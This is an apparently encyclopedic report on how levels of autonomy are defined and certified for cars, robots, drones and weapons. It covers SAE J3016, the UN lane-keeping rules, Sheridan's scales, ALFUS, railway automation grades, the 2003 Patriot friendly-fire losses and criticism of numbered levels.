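# Certifying Levels of Autonomy in Automated Driving, Robotics and Military Systems

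## What a level of autonomy is and what certifying one involves

A level of autonomy is a category in a scheme that sorts machines by which tasks they do and which are left to a person. Engineers, regulators and armed forces have drawn up such schemes for cars, surgical robots, drones and weapons, often as a numbered list that runs from no automation to machines that operate without a person. In certification, someone with the authority to do so (a government office, a military command or sometimes the manufacturer) declares a particular machine fit for a particular use.

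Defining a level of autonomy has less to do with certifying one than the word "level" suggests. SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, publishes the best-known scheme, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels numbered 0 to 5. The document is voluntary and imposes no legal requirements on car makers. Its terms gain legal force only when a legislature or regulator adopts them and attaches duties to them.

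### Who acts, who watches, who rescues

Three questions lie behind most of the schemes.

The first is who acts, which for cars means who performs the driving task: steering, braking, watching and reacting, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. SAE International excludes the choice of destination and departure time from this task, so a car that picks its own route does not get a higher level on SAE's scale for doing so.

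A level of autonomy also specifies who watches. A machine can steer while a person remains responsible for noticing hazards, such as a lorry tyre in the road. Watching is different from being reachable. SAE gives the example of a telephone, where someone who hears it ring was not necessarily monitoring it. Much regulation depends on this difference, because a person who only has to be reachable can do something else in the meantime.

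The last question is who takes over when the machine cannot continue, a role called the fallback. It is needed when something breaks or when the machine reaches the edge of its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. One of SAE's examples of an operating domain is a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. If a person is responsible for the fallback, the system issues a takeover request, telling the person to resume control. If the machine is responsible, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which for a car is a stable stop, preferably out of traffic. A person who takes over may keep driving instead of stopping.

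The same questions apply to other machines but are harder to answer. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, and a surgical robot that freezes with an instrument inside the patient may leave the patient no safer. The designers of such machines have to work out for themselves what a safe end state would be.

### One lane-keeping function, three arrangements

When a function keeps a car in its motorway lane and at a proper distance from the car ahead, the steering and braking may look identical from outside in all three arrangements below.

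| Duty | Driver watching | Driver reading, on call | Nobody on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Noticing hazards and responding | Driver | Machine | Machine |
| Noticing the edge of the operating domain | Driver | Machine | Machine |
| Fallback | Driver | Driver, after a takeover request | Machine |
| SAE level | 2 | 3 | 4 |

When a driver supervises the system, its designers expect it to miss some hazards. In countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules, such systems fall under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which has legal force, unlike SAE's document. The driver remains responsible throughout, so a missed hazard is not in itself a failure if the driver catches it, and much of the testing has to establish whether the driver is still paying attention. The car must check for hands on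 the wheel, eyes on the road or both, warn a driver who becomes disengaged, and stop if the driver doesn't respond. UNECE acknowledges that this monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot detect a wandering mind. Drivers also tend to supervise a good system less closely than a bad one, so improving the system can make them less likely to catch its remaining errors.

If the driver is allowed to read while the car drives, the system must handle hazards and detect when it is reaching its own limits. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), also legally binding where countries apply it, covers this case for lane-keeping systems on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The first version capped the speed at 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it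 can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

The machine now has to meet a standard of driving. It must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and for some situations the regulation has numbers. Suppose a slower car cuts in ahead. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the current closing speed *v*, satisfies

time to collision > *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

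and if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The first term is the gap that closes while the car sheds the closing speed by braking at 6 m/s², divided by that closing speed to turn it into a time, and the second is a fixed allowance for delay. At a closing speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h) the threshold comes to about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of some 12 metres. For a tighter cut-in the regulation accepts that a crash may be unavoidable, but the system may not respond by switching itself off.

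The handover, which did not exist in the first arrangement, can fail in several new ways. The request may come too late, or the driver may be asleep or grab the wheel without having looked up. Under the United Nations rule, the car must have detected at least two separate signs that the driver is available (such as blinking and a deliberate head movement) within the last 30 seconds. Without them, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a takeover request. Any film on the car's own screen stops when the request begins. The request must escalate within 4 seconds. If nobody responds, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop, no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began and normally with braking no harder than 4 m/s².

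By these figures, a car whose driver passes out at 130 km/h could travel for 55 seconds and then brake for about 9 more, covering a little over two kilometres with only the system in control. This assumes that every check takes as long as the rule permits, that the stopping manoeuvre starts at the 10-second mark, and that the car does not slow down before then. The takeover request is therefore a poor safeguard on its own, and the system has to keep driving competently while it waits for a response.

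SAE International classifies a driving system as Level 3 if it can reach a minimal risk condition in some of the circumstances that require one but not all, because its designers still rely on a person for the rest. A car that stops itself when nobody responds to its request to take over may therefore still be Level 3.

In the third arrangement, Level 4, the designers rely on nobody. The person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep when the motorway ends, in which case the car has to find somewhere to stop. The machine also takes over some duties that people hardly notice they perform. SAE's example is a faulty brake that pulls the car to one side. At Level 2 the driver feels the pull and corrects it, and at Level 3 the person on call should still respond to an obvious mechanical fault even if no takeover request comes. At Level 4 the machine must detect the fault, correct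 for it and bring the car to a stop. Testers therefore have to cause faults deliberately. They need to know what happens when the main power supply fails, when a computing module fails, or when there is no hard shoulder. The designers need backup power and spare computers so that enough of the system keeps working to stop the car safely. The European Union has separate approval rules for vehicles of this kind, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

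### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers and many roboticists use another set of terms for levels of autonomy. A person is in the loop if the machine cannot take a given action until that person decides on it, as when an operator must approve each shot. A person is on the loop if the machine acts unprompted while the person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop if the machine acts with no one supervising the action or able to intervene.

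These phrases apply to individual decisions, not to a whole machine. A drone may navigate with its operator out of the loop and still need a human decision before it fires. The phrases fit cars only loosely. The driver watching over a Level 2 car is on the loop for steering but also does part of the driving. The driver who is reading is out of the loop but has a duty to come back into it. Researchers who study drivers also use the phrases to describe attention, so they count a driver who should be supervising but is daydreaming as out of the loop. In this report, the phrases refer to the role a person has been given.

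An on-the-loop operator's control over a system depends on the time available to intervene. An operator with half a second to veto an interception cannot realistically use that veto.

### Why a level does not measure skill

SAE International says that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". No test or set of tests can establish a feature's level, because the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what the manufacturer expects of the user. A person who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car is therefore still classified as the person on call to take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 is a Level 4 prototype even while a test driver sits at the wheel ready to take over. A Level 5 system remains Level 5 even if it meets a road it cannot handle.

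The levels also do not rank systems by quality. Driverless airport shuttles have run for decades on fixed courses, behind barriers that keep everyone else out. They are Level 4 because nobody aboard has any driving duties. SAE points out that a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build, and the same reasoning applies to Level 2. A good Level 2 car may cope with merging lorries, faded markings and heavy rain, none of which the shuttle could handle. It is Level 2 because its maker keeps a person responsible for its mistakes. An accurate description of a system needs both its level and its operating domain, but advertisements tend to give only the level, or neither.

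If the manufacturer assigns the level, and the law sets stricter requirements for Level 3 systems than for Level 2 systems, a manufacturer with a capable product has a reason to call it Level 2 and leave the responsibility with the customer. SAE's definitions do not prevent this, and it is hard to see how a purely descriptive scheme could.

### The forms of certification

Authorities almost always approve a machine for a particular use, rather than a level such as "Level 3" in the abstract. The level helps determine which rules apply. Six forms of approval recur across driving, robotics and the military.

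Type approval is a government authority's approval of a vehicle model before sale. Under the United Nations lane-keeping rule, the manufacturer submits design documents and a representative vehicle. A technical service, a testing body working for the authority, then audits the manufacturer's safety analysis and tests the car on a track and on public roads. The audit matters because track tests cannot cover every situation. UNECE words its Level 2 requirements according to how an assessor can check them. They cover what the system "shall" do, what it "shall aim to" do, and what engineers must have designed it to do. The last is easier to verify from the design than from the car's behaviour. UNECE also requires in-service monitoring, in which the manufacturer continues to collect safety data after approval. Countries that apply the same UN rule recognise one another's approvals, and the United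 Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to the lane-keeping regulation. National traffic law still determines what the driver of an approved car may lawfully do. Great Britain also keeps its own list of vehicles that count as self-driving, described in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

Under self-certification, the system used in the United States, the manufacturer declares that a new car meets the federal safety standards, based on its own tests and analysis. No official approves the model before sale. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, tests a sample of cars afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls. The declaration covers only matters for which a standard exists, which is a serious limitation for a new technology.

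A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer writes it, and where the law requires one, an authority or an independent assessor checks it for flaws and decides whether to accept it. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms relied on the method long before anyone applied it to cars. It suits machines for which nobody yet knows the right test. But the developer chooses the argument and much of the evidence, so the quality of the review depends heavily on how well the reviewer understands the system.

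An operating permit allows a company to run particular vehicles in a particular place. A state, city or transport regulator grants it, usually based on test records, insurance, emergency plans and the company's past conduct. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for instance, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. The regulator can suspend a permit quickly, whereas taking a model off the road is much harder once it has been sold to private owners.

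In the United States, surgical robots usually reach the market through medical device clearance by the Food and Drug Administration. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Laboratory tests are often enough, though some devices also need clinical data. The riskiest devices need a fuller approval, normally based on clinical trials. The agency clears a device for stated medical uses, not for a level of autonomy.

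Armed forces test and approve the machines they themselves want to use, and the evidence is often secret. Engineers check that the system meets its specification (verification) and that the specification suits the real use (validation). Troops then try it in realistic conditions, lawyers review new weapons, and commanders or defence officials decide whether to field it. For certain autonomous weapons, the Pentagon adds a senior review before formal development and another before fielding.

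A single machine may need more than one kind of certification or permit. An American robotaxi is typically built on a vehicle that its manufacturer has self-certified, and in a state such as California it also needs an operating permit before it can carry passengers.

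## The first autonomy scales, 1978 to 2012

The practice of numbering levels of autonomy comes from research on underwater robots. In the 1970s commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at a high rate, and engineers wanted to send down cameras and mechanical arms that a person could control from the surface. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined how a human operator and a computer might divide that work. They were interested in jobs that were partly automated, at a time when many engineers thought of a job as either automated or manual.

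A student in their laboratory was building one such case, a mechanical arm that an operator could teach to unscrew a nut. The operator places the gripper on the nut, sets the strength of the grip and records a half turn. The computer then repeats the half turn, pulling on the nut after each one. Strong resistance means the nut is still on the thread, so the arm makes another half turn. When the resistance drops, the computer returns control to the operator, who can also take over at any time by pulling on the control stick. Sheridan called this supervisory control, in which the machine makes its own decisions for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and intervenes or reprograms it when necessary.

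### Ten levels for a single decision

The ten levels apply to a single decision within a task, such as whether to tug now, not to the robot as a whole. The original table runs to three pages, so most later writers quote a condensed version from 2000.

At level 1 of the condensed list, the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers the operator a set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At these four levels the person still has to act. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, reports only if it decides to at level 9, and ignores the person at level 10.

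The lower steps change how much advice the person gets, the middle ones change whether the machine needs the person's consent, and most of the upper ones change only what the machine reports to the person. The step from 5 to 6 matters most for safety, because the machine stops waiting for approval and acts unless the operator vetoes the action. If the operator is looking at another screen, the arm does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. The scale does not specify how long the operator should have to veto the action.

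The 1978 wording of the lowest level differs slightly. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) says that the human does the whole job until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. This makes sense for a remote arm, because a computer may be driving the joints however little it decides.

Sheridan and Verplank meant the list to describe design options. It had no legal force, came with no tests, and did not say who should step in when the arm jams. In 2000 Sheridan remarked that "surprisingly, the level descriptions as published have been taken more seriously than were expected", a comment that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Shneiderman himself objects that a single scale assumes more automation always means less human control. He thinks designers can aim for a lot of both.

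### Four functions instead of one ladder

Sheridan later helped to divide the single scale by function. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function gets its own level, so a system can be highly automated in one function and manual in another.

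The ground proximity warning system in an airliner alerts pilots who are about to fly into the ground. The table lists it alongside a later system on US Air Force F-16 fighters that performs the escape manoeuvre itself.

| Function | Airliner warning system | F-16 collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Machine reads height, speed and rate of descent | Machine reads position, speed and attitude |
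| Analysing it | Machine works out whether the ground is approaching too fast | Machine predicts the flight path and compares it with a terrain map |
| Deciding | Machine recommends one action, to pull up | Machine chooses when to begin the escape |
| Acting | Pilot pulls up | Machine rolls the wings level and pulls up, though the pilot can override it |

Parasuraman and colleagues placed the airliner system's advice at level 4 of the ten, a single suggestion that the pilot may ignore. That level is correct for the decision but misleading for the other stages, because the machine does nearly all the sensing and analysis and none of the flying. Testers need to distinguish these stages because false alarms come from the sensing and analysis, while a pilot's hesitation is a problem in the flying.

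The model was intended to help designers decide what to automate. A designer proposes a level for each function, then asks how it would affect the person's workload, understanding of the situation, alertness to the machine's errors and long-term skill. The designer then considers reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* gives some experimental support for treating the functions separately. It reports that people and computers drawing up options together did worse than either did alone. It is less certain that the model predicts behaviour in a real control room. Jamieson and Skraaning, who defend research in realistic settings, accept that models of this type may not describe how operators of complex systems behave.

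### Scoring military drones

The US military wanted a way to describe how capable its unmanned vehicles were and how capable the next ones should be. In 2002 Bruce Clough of the Air Force Research Laboratory published a chart of Autonomous Control Levels. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) explains that a radio-controlled drone is at level 0, a drone that flies a pre-planned mission is at level 1, and each further level adds abilities to the one below. The middle levels include coping with faults and coordinating with other aircraft. Clough's chart ended at level 10, full autonomy, although the 2020 survey describes a version that stops at 9.

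Clough's levels measure something different from Sheridan's. A drone that can replan its route around a storm ranks higher on Clough's chart even if its operator must approve every new route, a requirement that would keep it at level 5 on Sheridan's older scale. Clough's chart was descriptive, and no aircraft needed a level to fly. But Pentagon planners used it as a timetable by plotting current drones and future goals on it.

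ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, was a more ambitious attempt. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, began coordinating it in 2003 with military and civilian agencies, and contractors joined soon afterwards. After 17 workshops, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) set out a scheme with three axes. Mission complexity includes time limits, precision and the presence of an adversary. Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, moving objects and radio interference. Human independence is how much the machine senses, plans and does without its operator.

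The working group used a washing machine to show why the framework needed three axes. The machine runs a whole cycle without help, but nobody would call it highly autonomous, because its task is simple and conditions inside the drum vary little. By the time the framework came out, the group had renamed its central idea "contextual autonomous capability" and kept "level of autonomy" for the human-independence axis alone.

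To score a vehicle, an assessor breaks its mission into tasks and rates the vehicle on a set of measures for each axis. One measure is the percentage of the mission that the onboard computers plan and carry out, and another is how much time a person spends interacting with the vehicle. The score for an axis is a weighted average:

axis score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where each *m* is the score on one measure and each *w* is the weight the assessor gives it. Suppose a bomb-disposal robot scores 2 out of 10 for planning its own mission and 6 for working without an operator's attention. With equal weights its human independence is 4. If the assessor decides that planning matters three times as much, it falls to 3, and the robot hasn't changed at all. Huang and colleagues allowed that someone could average the three axes into one index but thought the result would probably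 be too simple to be useful.

NIST's notes from one workshop describe a project with a separate eight-point scale for each of four functions. The project's managers preferred a single number, so that they could say "my vehicle is a 5", but its developers resisted combining the scales.

RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* describes ALFUS as a model for combining the results of other tests, which seems right. ALFUS itself had no course to complete or mark to reach. It contained one idea that a certifier could use, that risk grows with the gap between the capability a mission requires and the capability the vehicle has. But using this idea means measuring both, and Huang and colleagues conceded that how to measure a machine's ability to sense, analyse and plan was still an open question.

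ALFUS terms were adopted more widely than ALFUS scores. By 2007 the terms had begun to appear in standards for unmanned vehicles, in a Pentagon safety guide and in a programme to measure the performance of search-and-rescue robots. The main military partner was the Army's Future Combat Systems, then the largest planned family of robots in the Department of Defense, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. No regulator is known to have made an ALFUS score a condition of approval.

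### Railways: a ladder that led to approval

Urban railways did connect levels of automation with certification. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes technical standards, defined grades of automation in IEC 62290 (first published in 2006) and safety requirements for driverless trains in IEC 62267 (2009). Both standards are voluntary, but a transport authority can require them in a contract, and a safety authority can accept compliance as part of the evidence for opening a line.

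| Grade | Starting and stopping | Watching the track | Safe departure | Staff on the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver, with automatic protection | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Machine | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Machine | Barriers or sensors | Usually an attendant | Attendant |
| 4 | Machine | Barriers or sensors | Machine | None required |

There is also a grade 0, for trains that a driver runs on sight, like trams in a street.

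Each grade lists the functions and who performs them, so a railway moving up a grade can see which human tasks it must replace. Between grades 2 and 3, for instance, it no longer has a driver at the front watching the track. IEC 62267 lists the hazards this creates, such as a passenger falling onto the rails, and possible safeguards. The transport authority then analyses its own line and chooses among safeguards such as glass doors along the platform edge or sensors that stop the trains when something falls onto the track.

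A closed track makes this manageable. IEC 62267 applies to trains on an exclusive guideway, where there are no cyclists or oncoming lorries and a train cannot swerve. The signalling system tracks each train's position and controls when it may enter each stretch of track, and a train that loses contact brakes. Engineers can therefore write a fairly complete list of what might go wrong and show a safety authority how they have dealt with each hazard. Equipment such as doors replaces much of the driver's watching, and an inspector can test it directly. Stopping is not always safe, since a train on fire in a tunnel should normally continue to the next station, but engineers can plan for that too.

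The authority approves a whole line, including its platforms and control room, and a change of grade means rebuilding part of it. When Paris converted Line 1 of its Métro from drivers to grade 4, the operator fitted platform doors along the line before the first driverless trains carried passengers in November 2011. Trains with and without drivers shared the track for about a year. Road authorities cannot do the equivalent for a car that can go anywhere, so the success of the railway grades is only weak evidence that numbered levels could be used to certify cars.

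### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and incoming missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them by features such as speed, height and path. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to order each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires on objects it has classified as threats unless the operator stops it. These modes correspond closely to levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's list. The argument for automatic mode is that a ballistic missile leaves the operator very little time to decide.

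On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. According to the British board of inquiry, the Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working, and the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its operators had no wider picture of the airspace to compare with their screen. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

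Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. The system had again reported a missile where there was an aircraft. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, in *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the battery to make its launchers ready to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, readying them caused it to fire. Between the two losses, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and damaged it, without killing anyone.

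In both cases, a human formally had the power to prevent the shooting. In the Tornado case, the crew made the decision to fire, but almost all the information they could check in a minute came from the system they were supposed to be checking. A stricter label for the operating mode would probably have added little.

In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, judged Patriot successful against ballistic missiles. It blamed the friendly-fire losses on a combination of poor identification of friendly aircraft, poor links between batteries, and a largely automatic way of operating that crews had learned to trust. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With dozens of batteries tracking that traffic, the system had millions of chances to misidentify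 a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The Board wanted operators to oversee and control the system's major actions more closely.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the human side of the losses for the Army. He criticised what he called undisciplined automation, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to operators without asking whether people can do it. He also found that soldiers running the system trusted it uncritically. In his view, supervising an automatic weapon takes more expertise than operating a manual one, because the supervisor has to recognise the rare case in which the machine is wrong. The Army's training relied on routine drills, which do little to build that judgement. Hawley's diagnosis fits the Tornado case closely, and later experiments on supervising automation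 are also relevant to it.

### The advice to abandon levels

By 2012 Pentagon offices had spent years writing definitions of autonomy and plans for moving from one level to the next. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) called the levels counter-productive and recommended that the offices stop this work. The report was advisory, not official policy.

One objection was that a vehicle is rarely at a single level, because people and the computer divide the work differently for each function and may change that division during a mission. The Defense Science Board thought planners had misread Sheridan by turning his vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment into a ranking of machines by difficulty.

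The Board worried more about how levels affected design. A programme that aims for the next level adds functions to the computer and neglects the displays and tools people use to work with it. The resulting machines perform well in the situations their designers modelled and badly in others, so the armed forces have to add staff to compensate. The report cited Hawley's work on Patriot and gave friendly-fire deaths as an example of the new ways more autonomous systems can fail. It also suggested that talk of levels encouraged commanders to fear machines with no limits, although people supervise every such system to some degree.

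The Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine three aspects of a system instead of using levels. The first is which tasks the computer does at each rank, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander. The second is how that division of tasks changes between take-off, the main mission and landing. The third is the trade-offs of each improvement. For example, a route planner that finds the best path for expected conditions may cope worse with unexpected ones.

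This is good advice for a designer, but it is less useful to an official who has to decide whether a machine may be used, because the resulting description, though detailed, doesn't specify when extra evidence is required. Such officials also had little test evidence to rely on. According to the same report, the autonomous technology then in the field had bypassed the formal test process because of the urgent demands of war, and testers had few measures or facilities for it.

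The case for keeping levels rests mostly on this administrative need. RoboticLab points out that buyers can use a level to judge roughly what to expect, planners can use it in preparing missions, and regulators can apply different rules to different systems. Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, has also argued for defined categories. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported her saying that the Pentagon's existing categories sort unmanned aircraft by size, weight and altitude, not by what the aircraft can do for themselves. These arguments do not answer the Board's complaint about design, but they don't have to. The railway grades avoid most of that complaint because they assign named functions to people or equipment on a particular line and do not rate the train's intelligence.

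The Board's proposal had some influence. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, was still presenting its three-part framework to industry three years later. But levels remained in use. Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, found several competing scales in aviation and called the whole idea of levels unsound. The Pentagon also continued to classify machines. In November 2012, four months after the Board's report, it issued Directive 3000.09, which divides weapons into unnumbered classes according to the operator's role.

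## How cars and weapons were sorted into classes, 2012 to 2021

In January 2012, ten months before the Pentagon issued its directive, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published five classes for cars: driver only, assisted, partially automated, highly automated and fully automated. German road law required drivers to pay attention throughout a journey, and BASt's project group wanted to know how much of the driving a machine could do before a driver who relied on it broke the law. The legal boundary fell between partial and high automation, the first class in which the driver may stop watching the road.

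The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, published its own five levels of automation, numbered 0 to 4, in a non-binding policy statement in May 2013. The top level covered any car that could complete a trip without a driver ready to take over.

SAE International first published its taxonomy, J3016, in January 2014. SAE acknowledges that it largely adopted the BASt classes. It added a sixth level, for a car that can drive anywhere a person can, and changed the names, which still confuses readers of German documents. BASt's "highly automated" car is at SAE Level 3, which SAE calls "conditional" automation. SAE uses "high" automation for Level 4, which BASt called "full".

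In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Federal Automated Vehicles Policy replaced NHTSA's levels with SAE's, which are defined in J3016. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, this made J3016 the de facto global standard. The policy was guidance, so the levels still had no legal force of their own.

### The six levels

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and braking | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
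|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Machine does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Machine | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Machine | Machine | Person on call | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Limited |
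| 5 | Full driving automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Unlimited |

Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. Levels apply to the feature in use, not to the whole car. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and driving it with all of them switched off is Level 0.

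SAE International requires a Level 5 car to drive itself wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive in its region of the world, so it may pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm. A car that stays inside the United States for purely legal or commercial reasons can still be Level 5. The boundary between Levels 4 and 5 matters little for certification, since authorities approve machines for particular uses anyway.

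SAE has revised the document three times without changing the level numbers. The first edition used the term "driving modes", which the September 2016 edition replaced with the operating domain, a more exact concept that covers weather, lighting and road type. In June 2018 SAE added more terms and corrected some errors. It prepared the April 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), through a joint working group with members from nine countries.

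The 2021 edition appears to be the latest. SAE International and ISO began work on a successor in August 2023 and plan to issue it as a technical specification, but in September 2026 the British standards catalogue still listed the 2021 edition as current and under review.

### From Level 2 to Level 3: the driver may look away

A Level 2 feature steers and brakes but recognises only some of the things it might hit, so the driver has to notice the rest. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained the boundary to SAE International's magazine in 2021 using Super Cruise, a General Motors system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. If another car cuts in, or something falls off a lorry ahead, the driver may have to act without any warning. Super Cruise is therefore Level 2, however smoothly it drives, and a camera checks that the driver is facing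 the road for the same reason.

SAE International's definition of a system failure excludes brief lapses caused by the built-in limits of a Level 1 or 2 feature, which leaves the driver to handle them. For example, if a Level 2 car does not react to a lorry stopped across its lane because it was never designed to recognise one, SAE does not count this as a system failure. The exclusion does not apply to Level 3 features, because they are designed to do all of the monitoring.

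As SAE defines them, Level 3 and 4 features must enforce their own operating domain, which means they do not engage outside the conditions they are meant for. SAE does not expect this of Level 2, so a driver may be able to switch on a motorway feature on a road with junctions and pedestrians.

The last difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is how much time the driver gets to take over. A Level 2 feature can switch off at once and leave the driver to do all the driving, while a Level 3 system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after a takeover request. SAE gives no exact figure. Regulators chose the 10 seconds in the United Nations lane-keeping rule because they needed a number that a technical service could test.

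### From Level 3 to Level 4: nobody has to respond

The 2021 edition clarifies that a car does not qualify for Level 4 if it can only sometimes bring itself to a safe stop without the driver. Wendling's example is a car that pulls onto the hard shoulder where there is one but may need the driver on a bridge without one.

The edition also separates the fallback from what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy. Suppose a traffic-jam feature asks the driver to take over because the jam has cleared, and the driver doesn't respond. The car may then stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights, which on a motorway is better than driving on with nobody in charge but much worse than reaching the shoulder. SAE treats this stop as an emergency function of the vehicle, not as part of the automated driving system, so it does not count towards Level 4.

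A person also has less authority over the machine at Level 4 than at Level 3. A Level 3 car must give up control as soon as the person on call asks for it, because that person may have felt a broken suspension that the car has not detected. A Level 4 car may delay the handover to finish a manoeuvre, for example if it is halfway round a tight bend or travelling in a convoy with gaps too small for human reactions.

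Wendling described remote support as one of the most difficult subjects in the revision. For example, a driverless taxi stuck behind a double-parked van might signal a control room because it can only get past by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. If someone there steers the taxi round the van with a joystick, Wendling calls this remote driving and puts the taxi at Level 3. The taxi is at Level 4 if it carries out the manoeuvre itself on instructions from the control room, which is remote assistance. Earlier editions placed every vehicle built to run without a driver aboard at Level 4 or 5. Since 2021 such a vehicle can also be Level 3, with the person on call in a remote location.

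Neither a passenger nor an inspector who looked only at the car would notice a difference between the two taxis. To check the claimed level, an authority has to know how the company runs its control room and how often the staff there take control of a car.

### What a level does not promise

Under J3016, a system's level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do. The document contains no test, pass mark or minimum standard of driving. SAE International calls it a convention and its levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative".

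This limits what anyone can conclude from a wrong label. If a company advertises a Level 4 taxi that sometimes depends on a remote driver, a critic can fairly say that it is Level 3. SAE considers it a mistake to also call the taxi "non-compliant" or "unsafe", because J3016 sets no requirements.

### The case against the numbers

The social scientists Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe argued in 2020 that SAE's numbered levels make automation look like a straight line, on which machines replace people one task at a time and more automation is always better. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and similar criticism and finds that engineers, journalists and officials still treat the levels as a ranking, although SAE says they are not.

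SAE says its levels are categories and their numbers are only labels, like the numbers on buses, so it rules out fractions such as 2.5. But it hasn't been consistent. The same document lists, among its improvements on the BASt classes, distinctions that allow "a step-wise progression through the levels", so it is understandable that readers see the levels as successive steps.

Some suppliers market "Level 2+" systems, usually meaning that the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching. The plus sign suggests something close to Level 3, although the driver's duty to watch is the same as at Level 2. Kim and colleagues looked at owner's manuals for Level 2 systems from Tesla, Ford, Cadillac, BMW, Nissan and others, and found that the manuals left the levels out. Buyers therefore see the levels mentioned in advertisements and news stories, but not in the manual that explains what they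 have to do.

There is plenty of evidence that the public is confused, but less that J3016 is the cause. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before any Level 3 car was on sale in Europe. Most of those people had probably never read a definition of Level 3. Product names are at least as likely a cause, since in a 2019 comparison four out of ten cars had a Level 2 system with "pilot" in its name. The new evidence in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* is also thin. It consists of a three-hour workshop with seven European specialists and some illustrative documents.

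The complaint about the operating domain is stronger, because SAE International concedes it. A machine's role is separate from the conditions in which it performs that role, but SAE admits that its taxonomy "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels" for simplicity. Its remedy is to give the level and the operating domain together, which it calls a usage specification, a term few people outside engineering know.

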